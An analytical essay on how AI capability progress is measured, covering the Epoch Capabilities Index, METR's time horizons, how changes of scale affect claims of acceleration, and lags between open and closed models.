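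The ECI falls between these approaches. It accepts benchmarks with different discriminations and relies on their common logistic shape to recover the distances between models. Lewis also mentions a puzzle raised by the psychologist Joel Michell, a critic of measurement in his field. If every question were perfectly discriminating, so that all models above some threshold passed it and all models below failed, the results would give the order of the models but not the distances between them. One possible answer, Lewis suggests, is that a gradual rise in the chance of success carries more information than a simple pass or fail.

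Schools face a similar problem when measuring how much pupils learn over several years. A test for eight-year-olds is too easy for twelve-year-olds, so test designers link the tests for different ages into one scale, a procedure called vertical scaling. Lewis reports that some methods compress the upper part of the scale and others expand it. The same pupils can therefore appear to slow down or speed up as they get older, depending on the method, and there is little independent evidence about which method is right.

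Designers of human tests usually have far more data than Epoch. They may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people, while the ECI covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, according to Lewis. Epoch could strengthen the links between old and new benchmarks by running more old models on the new ones, but this helps only if the old models can solve some of the problems. GPT-4's score of 1% on OTIS Mock AIME gives little information about how far the model's ability is below the benchmark's difficulty.

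### Anthropic's use of the slope

If AI models start doing much of the work of developing their successors, capabilities may improve faster, and a change in the slope of an ability index could be a warning sign. Tracking the slope would usefully supplement asking staff how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how the questions were framed.

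Anthropic has its own version of the ECI. According to the website Globaia, Anthropic gives a figure for the index's trend in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. Globaia says METR used the same index in October 2026 when it assessed whether AI was accelerating research at the company, and that METR's figure was higher, mainly because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. It also reports METR's estimate that the pace of progress at the company had about doubled. Globaia's summary is second-hand and doesn't give the dates or the formula behind either trend figure.

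The usual way to express such a change is to divide the later slope by the earlier one. The index's arbitrary zero and unit don't affect this ratio. If the index rises by 15 points a year and then by 30, the ratio is 2. But this means capability improved twice as fast only if a point represents the same amount of improvement throughout the range. If each point above 160 represents half as much improvement as each point below it, going from 15 points a year below 160 to 30 points a year above it would not be an acceleration.

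The mix of benchmarks also has to stay comparable, because a developer that adds tests in the areas where it trains its models hardest could steepen its own index without intending to. The difference between Anthropic's figure and METR's also shows how much the newest models can affect a recent slope. Outsiders can't check those models' scores before release, and Globaia reports METR's view that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Even if the scale is sound, a steeper slope isn't evidence of any particular cause, since more computing power or a new training method could each produce one.

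## Task length as a scale

METR's time horizon expresses an AI model's ability in hours of skilled human work, whereas points on an ability index such as the ECI mean nothing outside the index. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Hours have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that the horizon doubles every few months, but it is less clear that ability doubles too.

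### From passes and failures to hours

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the current set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. To measure a task's length, METR times skilled people on it and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If it has no usable times, a researcher estimates the length. METR used estimates for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

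The AI model then tries each task several times, typically eight, and each try counts as a pass or a failure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that METR fits to these results:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the AI model's 50% horizon, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the logistic function. The equation closely resembles the ECI's, except that the logarithm of a measured time replaces the estimated difficulty. With natural logarithms, it simplifies to

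odds of success = (h/t)^β

Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 1. The AI model has even odds of completing a 60-minute task and 4-to-1 odds, or an 80% chance, of completing a 15-minute task, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. If β is 0.5, the curve is flatter and the 80% horizon falls to less than 4 minutes, although the 50% horizon is still an hour.

The calculation doesn't use the AI model's own working time. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns against reading the horizon as how long an AI model can work independently, and says many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

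### Six percentage points for each doubling

To measure the trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log h = a + b × release date

Undoing the logarithm gives h = e^(a + b × date), so a straight line in log hours is the same result as exponential growth in hours, with a doubling time of ln 2/b. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019 and 89 days for the period since 2024.

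Lewis found that the logarithm of the horizon is also nearly linear in the raw score, the share of METR's tasks that an AI model completes. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of about 6 percentage points in the raw score. So the exponential curve in hours and a fairly straight line in percent correct summarise almost the same information.

The figure of 6 points follows roughly from the range of task lengths. The range from one second to 30 hours spans 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, each doubling would contain about 6% of them (100/16.7). An AI model whose horizon doubled would then gain about 6 points, however steep its curve, until its horizon came close to the end of the range.

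Using human times still has an advantage over counting passes. If METR added a hundred half-hour tasks, raw scores could change a lot, but the horizons should change much less because the curve takes each task's length into account. This works only if there are enough tasks of the relevant lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range the leading AI models had reached that year. It argues that a developer could easily inflate its model's horizon, even by accident, and that the horizon may add little information beyond plain accuracy.

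### Real hours or a stretched scale

If capability is proportional to task length, recent progress looks enormous. Lewis gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizons are 293 and 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so one new version would represent more progress than everything from the earliest computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same gain is 1.3 doublings, which corresponds to about 8 points of raw score.

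Every exponential has this property, so the example doesn't depend on Opus 4.6 being unusual. If the horizon doubles every six months, the last seven months always add more hours to it than all earlier history did. Lewis finds this implausible as a description of capability.

He suggests that the exponential comes from how people work, because the time a person needs grows exponentially with difficulty:

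human time ≈ 10^(difficulty − the person's ability)

If the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, AI models that improve by equal steps in difficulty would multiply the length of the tasks they can do by the same factor at each step. Psychologists who study response times often use equations of this form. Lewis also cites METR's finding that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired to do the same maintenance tasks on METR's code. He doubts that a tenfold difference in speed means a tenfold difference in ability.

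A task may have no fixed length, since a two-hour task for one engineer may be a four-hour task for another. Timing slower engineers would raise every horizon. But if this doubled all the task lengths, it would double all the horizons and leave the doubling time unchanged. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the horizons themselves.

The case for using hours is strongest for economic questions. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and being able to hand over tasks twice as long could be worth about twice as much. Lewis accepts that this is reasonable, but he notes that METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work and that longer horizons have not translated straightforwardly into productivity. There is good evidence that the length of tasks AI models complete has grown exponentially, but concluding that capability has also grown exponentially requires a further assumption about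 what an hour represents, which METR's data can't provide.

### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log time with a flexible curve f that all the AI models share:

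log-odds of success = α − β·f(log t)

Here α is the AI model's ability, and f converts the time a task takes humans into difficulty. f can be nonlinear but never decreases, so longer tasks are never easier on average. A fuller version of the fit lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models, even though some take fifteen times as long as others. A small improvement can therefore move a model's horizon across most of that range. According to Nguyen and Fithian, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's logarithmic chart.

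To check that the bend wasn't just fitting noise, they repeatedly fitted the curves to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. They compared their fits with a version of METR's curve that gives every AI model the same steepness. This baseline had already predicted better than METR's usual version on nearly every measure. Both of their fits had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the differences for single AI models were usually inconclusive.

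Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities (α) without converting them to time. After they adjusted the zero point and unit, the abilities matched METR's log horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch, so its chart may be a better record of ability than of task length. If so, equal distances on the logarithmic chart are easier to interpret as steps in the log-odds of success than as multiples of human time.

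This criticism concerns what the horizons mean, and Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth. The fits don't use release dates, so the straight line over time is an empirical finding and isn't built into the method.

Their data also show that an AI model at its 50% horizon tends to solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, rather than having an even chance on each. If a model's repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of these sets of attempts would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

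### The seam between two sets of tasks

Epoch found an acceleration in the time horizon, among other metrics, but Lewis suspects that a switch between task sets contributed to it. METR's shortest tasks come from SWAA, a set of 66 single steps in software work, and most of the longer ones come from HCAST. Lewis found that progress sped up when AI models reached a raw score of about 25%, which is roughly where they have solved the SWAA tasks and start solving HCAST ones.

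If HCAST tasks have higher discrimination than SWAA tasks, a steady gain in ability would raise scores slowly on SWAA and faster on HCAST. The trend would then bend upwards where the tasks change from SWAA to HCAST, much as Lewis suspects the ECI did when evaluators added more reasoning tests.

He argues that HCAST tasks discriminate more because each is a chain of small steps that must all succeed. But chaining steps has the same effect as lengthening an answer scored by exact match. If loss falls at a steady percentage rate, the success rate rises later but no more steeply.

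A result from METR gives Lewis better support. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few real failures there flatten the whole curve. METR has no tasks above 30 hours to constrain the other end, and the flatter curve crosses 50% later. Lewis points out that one would expect this if short and long tasks had different discriminations and METR had to fit a single slope to both.

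However, METR also found that leaving out the SWAA tasks changed horizons by less than 10%, or about a seventh of a doubling, which is too little to cause the acceleration among recent AI models. This finding is weaker evidence about the change from earlier years, because METR hasn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on its current tasks. Including the SWAA tasks may therefore have exaggerated the contrast between the early trend and the later one, but it probably did not produce the fast growth since 2024.

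The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR moved from its original 170 tasks to the current 228 and changed its testing software, its estimate for the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214. The ratio between the two grew from 26 to 61, although neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the changes in the estimates to the new tasks and random variation between runs.

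### A plateau fitted in minutes

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as an exponential. In February 2026, they fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading AI models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025:

h = γ·σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here γ is the upper limit that the horizon approaches. The fitted curve's inflection, the point where growth in minutes begins to slow, was on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve and put the inflection far in the future.

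The fitted curve depends heavily on how its errors are measured. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 20% counts much more than missing GPT-4 by 20%, because GPT-4's time horizon is far shorter.

| AI model | Horizon | 20% error | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in log minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 min | 1.1 min | 1.2 | 0.033 |
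| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 min | 35 min | 1,197 | 0.033 |

The error on the newer AI model counts about a thousand times as much as the error on GPT-4 when both are measured in minutes, but the two count equally in log minutes. On the minutes scale, a curve could give GPT-4 a horizon of half a minute, less than a tenth of the measured value, and the squared error would be only 24.

The S-curve therefore depends almost entirely on the newest AI models. Four of them, released between April and November 2025, had horizons of 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes. These gains are fairly even in minutes, so they fit the nearly straight middle of an S-curve. METR's line in log minutes gives the older AI models equal weight, and over the whole period horizons grew exponentially.

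Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They measure both errors in minutes, but they fitted only their own curve on that scale. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to prove that a plateau is coming.

Their curve can be tested against later AI models. A logistic curve reaches half its upper limit at its inflection, which here falls on 6 June. The horizons on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so the curve must pass through roughly 100 to 110 minutes at the inflection. It should therefore level off at about 200 to 220 minutes, or around three and a half hours.

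Before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the same tasks. Its confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so it wasn't decisive. Opus 4.6 then reached 719 minutes on the current tasks, more than three times the limit. Part of that difference may come from the change of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the limit by the same proportion would put it at up to 340 minutes. METR's lowest estimate for Opus 4.6, which leaves out public tasks and allows for errors in task lengths, is 309 minutes. A plateau at the top of the adjusted range could therefore still be consistent with the Opus 4.6 result, though only narrowly.

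Time horizons clearly did not level off at three and a half hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, gives an early version of the AI model Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate is imprecise because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, but even the lower end of the interval is well above three and a half hours.

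A later plateau remains possible. Ge and colleagues also fitted a product of two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning, which stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR can hardly test this with its current tasks because the strongest AI models had already nearly exhausted them, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four trends in ability over time, including one that levels off. All four fit the data up to December 2025 about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the older results would rule out some of the trends, but when Moss added those results, all four still fit about equally well. The data therefore don't single out any long-range forecast, including an exponential one.

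### Horizons at 80% and 99%

Many uses of AI need more than a 50% chance of success, and the horizon at higher reliabilities depends heavily on the assumed success curve. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant hazard, which means that an AI model is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, as measured in human time. Success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

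chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

The chance is 80% when t = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should always be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon on the original tasks was 289 minutes, the predicted 80% horizon is 93 minutes. METR estimated 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50% horizon.

Part of this gap came from a mistake in METR's fitting. Until March 2026, the fit included a penalty on steep curves, similar to the one in the ECI's fit. METR found that the penalty had made every curve slightly too flat, which lowered the 80% horizons. It also generally raised the 50% horizons of strong AI models and lowered those of weak ones, so growth looked somewhat faster than it was. Removing the penalty cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

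The gap remained after the correction. METR's corrected curve implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, only a tenth of its 50% horizon. A constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of 231 minutes.

Ord has since changed his mind. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an additional number, k, that lets the hazard change during a task:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

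If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, an AI model becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was significantly below 1 for every AI model and usually about 0.6. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is much closer to METR's estimates.

The hazard can seem to fall because tasks differ in difficulty, even if AI models don't become more reliable as they work through a task. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but half of them are easy, with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a 50% horizon of 1 hour. Together they have a 50% horizon of 2.6 hours and an 80% horizon of 38 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter instead of a third. The hazard seems to fall because models tend to fail the hard tasks early. Real tasks vary in difficulty more than this. Moss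 estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI models as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

The disagreement grows at higher reliabilities. Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fitted only slightly better than the Weibull, but according to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, and he says the data can't settle the question. Few tasks are so easy that AI models fail them only once in a hundred attempts, and METR would need many attempts at such tasks to measure that failure rate.

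The choice of curve affects the horizon in hours more than it affects the trend. If k stays near 0.6, as it has so far, the 80% and 99% horizons are fixed fractions of the 50% horizon, so all three have the same doubling time and form parallel lines on a logarithmic chart. METR's tests on held-out tasks also favoured giving every AI model the same steepness, which makes the lines parallel too.

Errors that affect only the newest AI models can bend the line slightly. METR's rough correction for errors in task lengths lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36% but hardly changes the horizons of AI models before Opus 4.5. That removes 0.64 of a doubling, or about two months of progress at the 89-day pace. The correction matters more to someone deciding whether to trust Opus 4.6 with a full day's work, because it reduces the 50% horizon from 12 hours to less than 8.

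## Which claims survive a change of scale

METR's time horizons in minutes, the logarithms of those horizons, and the raw share of tasks solved describe nearly the same results but produce curves with different shapes. Some claims about progress hold on all three scales and on any other scale that ranks AI models in the same order. A little calculus is enough to distinguish these claims from those that depend on the choice of scale.

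### What a smooth conversion does to a curve

Let f(t) be the score at time t, and let g be a smooth, strictly increasing function that converts the score to another scale. The new curve is g(f(t)). Its slope and its curvature (the rate at which the slope changes) are

new slope = g′(f)·f′

new curvature = g″(f)·(f′)² + g′(f)·f″

Here f′ and f″ are the old slope and curvature, and progress accelerates when the curvature is positive. Since g′ is positive, the slope keeps its sign, so a rising curve still rises on the new scale. But the curvature can change sign, because g″ can be positive or negative.

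For example, f = t² accelerates, with f′ = 2t and f″ = 2. If g is the square root, the two terms of the new curvature, −1/t and 1/t, cancel, and the curve becomes a straight line. If g is the logarithm, the new curvature is −2/t², so progress slows down.

A change of scale can straighten any steadily rising curve. The conversion is the inverse of f, which replaces each score with the date on which the series reached it, so the new scores rise by one year every year. The claim that a single smooth series is accelerating is therefore true only on some scales. The exception is a moment when progress has stopped completely, because f′ is 0 there, so the first term vanishes and the curvature keeps its sign.

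### A sudden break in slope

A sudden change of pace is more robust. If the slope changes from a to b when the score is at level L, rescaling by g multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by g′(L), so the ratio b/a stays the same.

Suppose the log-odds of success rise by 1 unit a year until they reach 0, and by 2 units a year after that. At that point, the rate of increase also doubles for percent correct, from 25 to 50 percentage points a year, and for the odds, from 1 to 2 a year.

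But evaluators can't observe the slope at an instant, so they have to compare the gain between two releases before the break with the gain between two releases after it. The table shows the ratio of those gains if models come out at regular intervals and one comes out exactly at the break. The last column shows the odds when log-odds rise by a constant 1 unit a year, with no break.

| Time between releases | Log-odds | Percent correct | Odds | Odds, no break |
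|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.0 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| Three months | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| One month | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

With yearly releases, a series with no break seems to speed up 2.7 times when measured in odds, while a real doubling of speed looks like a 1.6-fold increase when measured in percent correct. Monthly releases would make it clear whether a break was real or an effect of the scale, but only if the scores were precise. A month of recent frontier progress on the ECI is about one point, and the confidence interval around a single model's score often spans ten points, so it is hard to tell whether the 2024 break in the ECI was a sudden change or a fast but smooth bend.

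A break can also come from the scale itself. If g has a kink at level L, with slope g₁ just below it and g₂ just above, the ratio of the new slopes is (g₂/g₁)·(b/a), so a steady trend appears to break at L. The boundary between METR's short and long task sets could act as a kink, and so could the edges of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. If the ability of AI models rose steadily, their time horizons would start growing faster at about 2 minutes and slow down again at about 30. Nguyen and Fithian's fitted curve is smooth, so these are tight bends rather than kinks, but the difference wouldn't be visible in models released months apart.

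Comparing several groups of developers could help show whether a break in the curve comes from a kink in the scale or from a new training method. A kink sits at a fixed level, so each group should show the break when it reaches that level, whatever the date. A new method becomes available at a particular time, so groups at different levels should speed up around the same date. The test is weaker if groups that are behind also adopt new methods late.

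### Order, dates and lags

Some claims survive every strictly increasing conversion g, even one with kinks. The ranking of AI models stays the same. The date on which a model first reached a level also stays the same, because if a score first reaches L in June, the converted score first reaches g(L) in June. The lag between two developers reaching a level is therefore unchanged, as is the time a developer took to get from one level to another. This holds only if the conversion applies to the final scores, since changing how each task is scored can reorder the models.

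Epoch AI used time lags to compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open model with the highest score so far on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

To judge significance, Epoch refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the refits. This test uses only the order of the two models in each refit, so a monotone transform doesn't change its result either. But the 5% threshold makes it easy for an open model to count as caught up. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

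Epoch also reports an average gap of 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Unlike the lag, this gap depends on the scale, because stretching the top of the index could double it without changing any dates.

Lags still depend on what the benchmarks test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6–7 months in cyber capabilities and about 7 months in reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture. Epoch warns that the four-month figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their most capable models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* measures the delay at a series of accuracy thresholds on the WeirdML coding benchmark instead of using a fitted index, but it has very little data.

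Lags at two levels also give a comparison of speed. The dates below come from the scores that Epoch published with its estimate.

| ECI level | Closed model | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | o3, 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 286 days |
| 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 256 days |
| Time from 147 to 150 | 113 days | 83 days | |

Based on these dates, open models crossed the range in about three-quarters of the time closed models took, and this would hold under any monotone transform of the ECI. The lag shrank by the same 30 days.

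The calculation shows how the method works, but it is weak evidence about these developers. The four scores span only three points, and each has a confidence interval about ten points wide. Another open model, GLM-5.1, had come within 0.06 points of 150 two weeks before Kimi K2.6.

The lags in the table are longer than Epoch's average partly because Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, above the 147 threshold and higher than o3's score. Under its own method, Epoch would compare Kimi K2.5 with the closed models of summer 2025, while the lag in the table starts at o3's release in April.

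This comparison needs two groups that cross the same range. It can't show whether the frontier moved faster in 2026 than in 2023, because the frontier crosses each range only once.

### When one gain contains another

Psychologists faced the same problem when comparing how much different groups of people learn or forget. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) is about experiments that measure the probability of a correct response. Loftus argued that such results matter only if they reflect something about an underlying process, such as memory. Researchers therefore have to specify how the probability relates to that process before they can interpret an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

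A change of scale can likewise reverse a conclusion about which developer improved more, or remove the difference between them. If developer A's score rises from 50% to 70% while developer B's rises from 80% to 92%, A gains more in percentage points (20 against 12), but B gains more in log-odds (1.06 against 0.85).

A change of scale can't alter which system gained more if their lines cross. Suppose A rises from 50% to 85% while B rises from 60% to 70%. A starts behind B and finishes ahead, so A gained more on every increasing scale. Memory researchers still have to distinguish between lines that cross and lines that don't. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* advises caution about any interaction in the proportion of items recalled if the lines don't cross, even if the interaction is statistically significant.

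This also explains why acceleration in a single series depends on the scale. Each year's gain starts where the previous year's ended, so neither gain contains the other, and there is always a scale on which the earlier gain looks larger.

The problem has practical consequences in education. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, studied whether the gap in reading scores between Black and white American children grows in the first years of school. When they applied plausible order-preserving transforms to the scores from two large surveys, the growth of the gap reversed in one survey and was greatly reduced in the other. Bond and Lang concluded that all the growth up to first grade probably came from scaling decisions.

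Comparisons of group averages are even less likely to survive a change of scale. If one developer's two models score 20% and 90% and another's both score 50%, the first developer has the higher average, 55% against 50%. Averaging the logarithms of the scores instead puts the second developer ahead. Epoch's lag avoids this problem because it compares the best model in each group.

### Jumps and years of progress

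A continuous, strictly increasing conversion g can neither create nor remove a true jump. If a curve jumps from 40 to 70 without passing through the values between, the converted curve jumps from g(40) to g(70), though the jump may look much smaller. An empty gap between clusters of training runs also remains after conversion, even though the number of peaks in the distribution can change. A pass mark can create jumps or hide them. With a pass mark of 60, a real jump from 10 to 40 disappears because both scores fail.

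On a chart of separate releases, though, every new record is a step, so researchers have to judge its size against the earlier trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, does this in years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a discontinuity as

(new score − last score)/(past progress per year) − years since the last score

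If a record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in 5 years, which is a 95-year discontinuity.

The size of a discontinuity in years depends on how the researcher extrapolates, even though a figure in years looks independent of the scale. Suppose a series runs 10, 20, 40 and then 160, one year apart. On a logarithmic scale, the last step is two doublings, or two years of earlier progress. On a linear scale, the step is 120, which is six years of progress at the previous year's pace of 20, or eight years at the average pace of 15, which AI Impacts uses to calculate past progress. After subtracting the year that passed, the discontinuity is one, five or seven years.

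AI Impacts would probably use the logarithmic scale here, because its researchers lean towards exponential trends when a series curves upwards. All three answers are also below its ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

The choice of trend makes a far larger difference for the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the ship about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of large warships, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which grows faster than any exponential.

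Trying several scales can show which conclusions don't depend on the choice of scale. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition competition in 2012, was not more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend in the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. This agreement supports the conclusion, although the earlier trend covered only two years of competitions. What the researcher measures can matter as much as the scale. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in their cost-effectiveness.

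Another option is to measure the new record's lead by how many months rivals take to match it. This measure needs no extrapolation and does not change under any monotone transform of the scores, but the lead is unknown until a rival catches up.

### Converting progress into computing power

A compute-equivalent gain is like a lag measured in compute. It is how many times more compute an older training method would need to match a newer one's performance. If the older method needs 1,000 units to reach some loss and the newer one needs 100, the gain is tenfold. Rescaling the loss doesn't change this figure, because the older method still needs 1,000 units to match what the newer one reaches with 100.

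The gain does depend on which older method serves as the reference and on the level of performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small networks of two kinds. Transformers are the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs are an older design. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a loss of 3.4, but 29 times as much to reach 2.5. (Both figures exclude the part of the loss that no model can remove.)

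The advantage grows because the Transformer's loss falls faster with compute. If C is the compute that the Transformer uses, its loss is a·C^(−α) and an LSTM's loss at the same compute is b·C^(−β), with α larger than β. Setting the losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute gives

compute-equivalent gain = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β − 1)

If α/β is 1.35 and developers use four times as much compute each year, the gain grows by 62% a year (a factor of 4^0.35), even if nobody improves the Transformer.

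Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which run only part of the network on each token, with LSTMs and ordinary Transformers. As training compute grows, the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year. They stay about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero. The same models can therefore show exponential algorithmic progress or none, depending on which architecture they are compared with.

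Well-known estimates of algorithmic progress can depend on the scale of training compute. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. Their results extrapolate to a gain of about 3,360-fold at 1.3×10²² training operations, the trend level for notable AI models in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the move from LSTMs to Transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data.

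The extrapolation is long, since the largest networks in their experiments had only 29 million parameters, and they acknowledge that the multipliers could be sensitive to the LSTM's exponent. But the dependence on the reference arises whenever one method's advantage over another changes with compute, whatever the exact numbers are.

Converting a score into compute also doesn't show how much capability that compute adds. A tenfold gain on this scale means that a developer can match an old result with a tenth of the compute, but it doesn't mean that a model trained with the original amount would be ten times as capable.

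### Choosing a scale by its use

A person who knows how they will use an AI model can choose the scale that matches what they stand to gain or lose. For many decisions, they don't need to settle which scale measures capability itself.

Exact match is appropriate when a partly right answer is worthless. If k parts must all be right, as with the tokens of a long answer, and each is right with chance p, the chance of success is pᵏ. In a search for a new proof or drug, one success among many failures may be enough, and the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table gives both chances for k = 100, assuming independence.

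| Success on one try | At least one success in 100 | 100 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 63% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 0.003% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 37% |
| 99.9% | Almost 100% | 90% |

The rise from 10% to 90% dominates an ordinary chart of percent correct, but it matters little to some users. Someone searching for a discovery gets nearly all the progress before the AI model reaches 10%, while someone who needs 100 right answers in a row gets it after the model passes 90%.

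The searcher also needs an easy way to recognise a success, such as a program that checks proofs. In METR's data, repeated tries at one task tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 tries at one problem help less than the table suggests.

When the stakes are money, the right scale depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose it costs $10 to run an AI model on a job and check the result, and $100 to have a person do the job. If the person takes over whenever the model fails, the average cost is

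10 + 100·(1 − p)

Every 10-point rise in the success rate then saves another $10, whether it is from 20% to 30% or from 80% to 90%. Because equal steps are worth equal amounts, percent correct is an interval scale for this employer. Below 10%, though, using the model costs more than hiring the person, so the employer should not use it and saves nothing. If the success rate rose steadily, savings would stay at zero until it reached 10% and then rise steadily, so the kink at 10% is real for the employer.

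If the employer instead reruns the model until it succeeds, and the tries are independent, the average cost is $10/p. Raising the success rate from 10% to 20% cuts that cost from $100 to $50, while raising it from 80% to 90% saves only about $1.40. The same calculations work in hours when delay matters more than money.
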